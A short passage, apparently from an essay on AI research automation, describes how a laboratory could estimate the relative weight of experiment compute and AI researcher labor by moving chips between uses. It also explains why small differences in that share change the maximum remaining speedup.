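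A laboratory could also estimate the relative weight of experiment compute and AI labor without market prices. It could move a tenth of its experiment chips to running AI researchers and see whether progress speeds up or slows down. If small moves in either direction make no difference, the last chip is equally valuable in both uses, and the share of chips in each use gives the relative weight. Human researchers' pay still has to be counted as labor.

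The share needs to be measured precisely because small differences in it greatly change the maximum remaining speedup. If the share had risen from 0.50 to 0.66 after a doubling, the laboratory could speed up by at most another factor of 2.8 on the same chips, compared with about 16 if it had risen to only 0.57.
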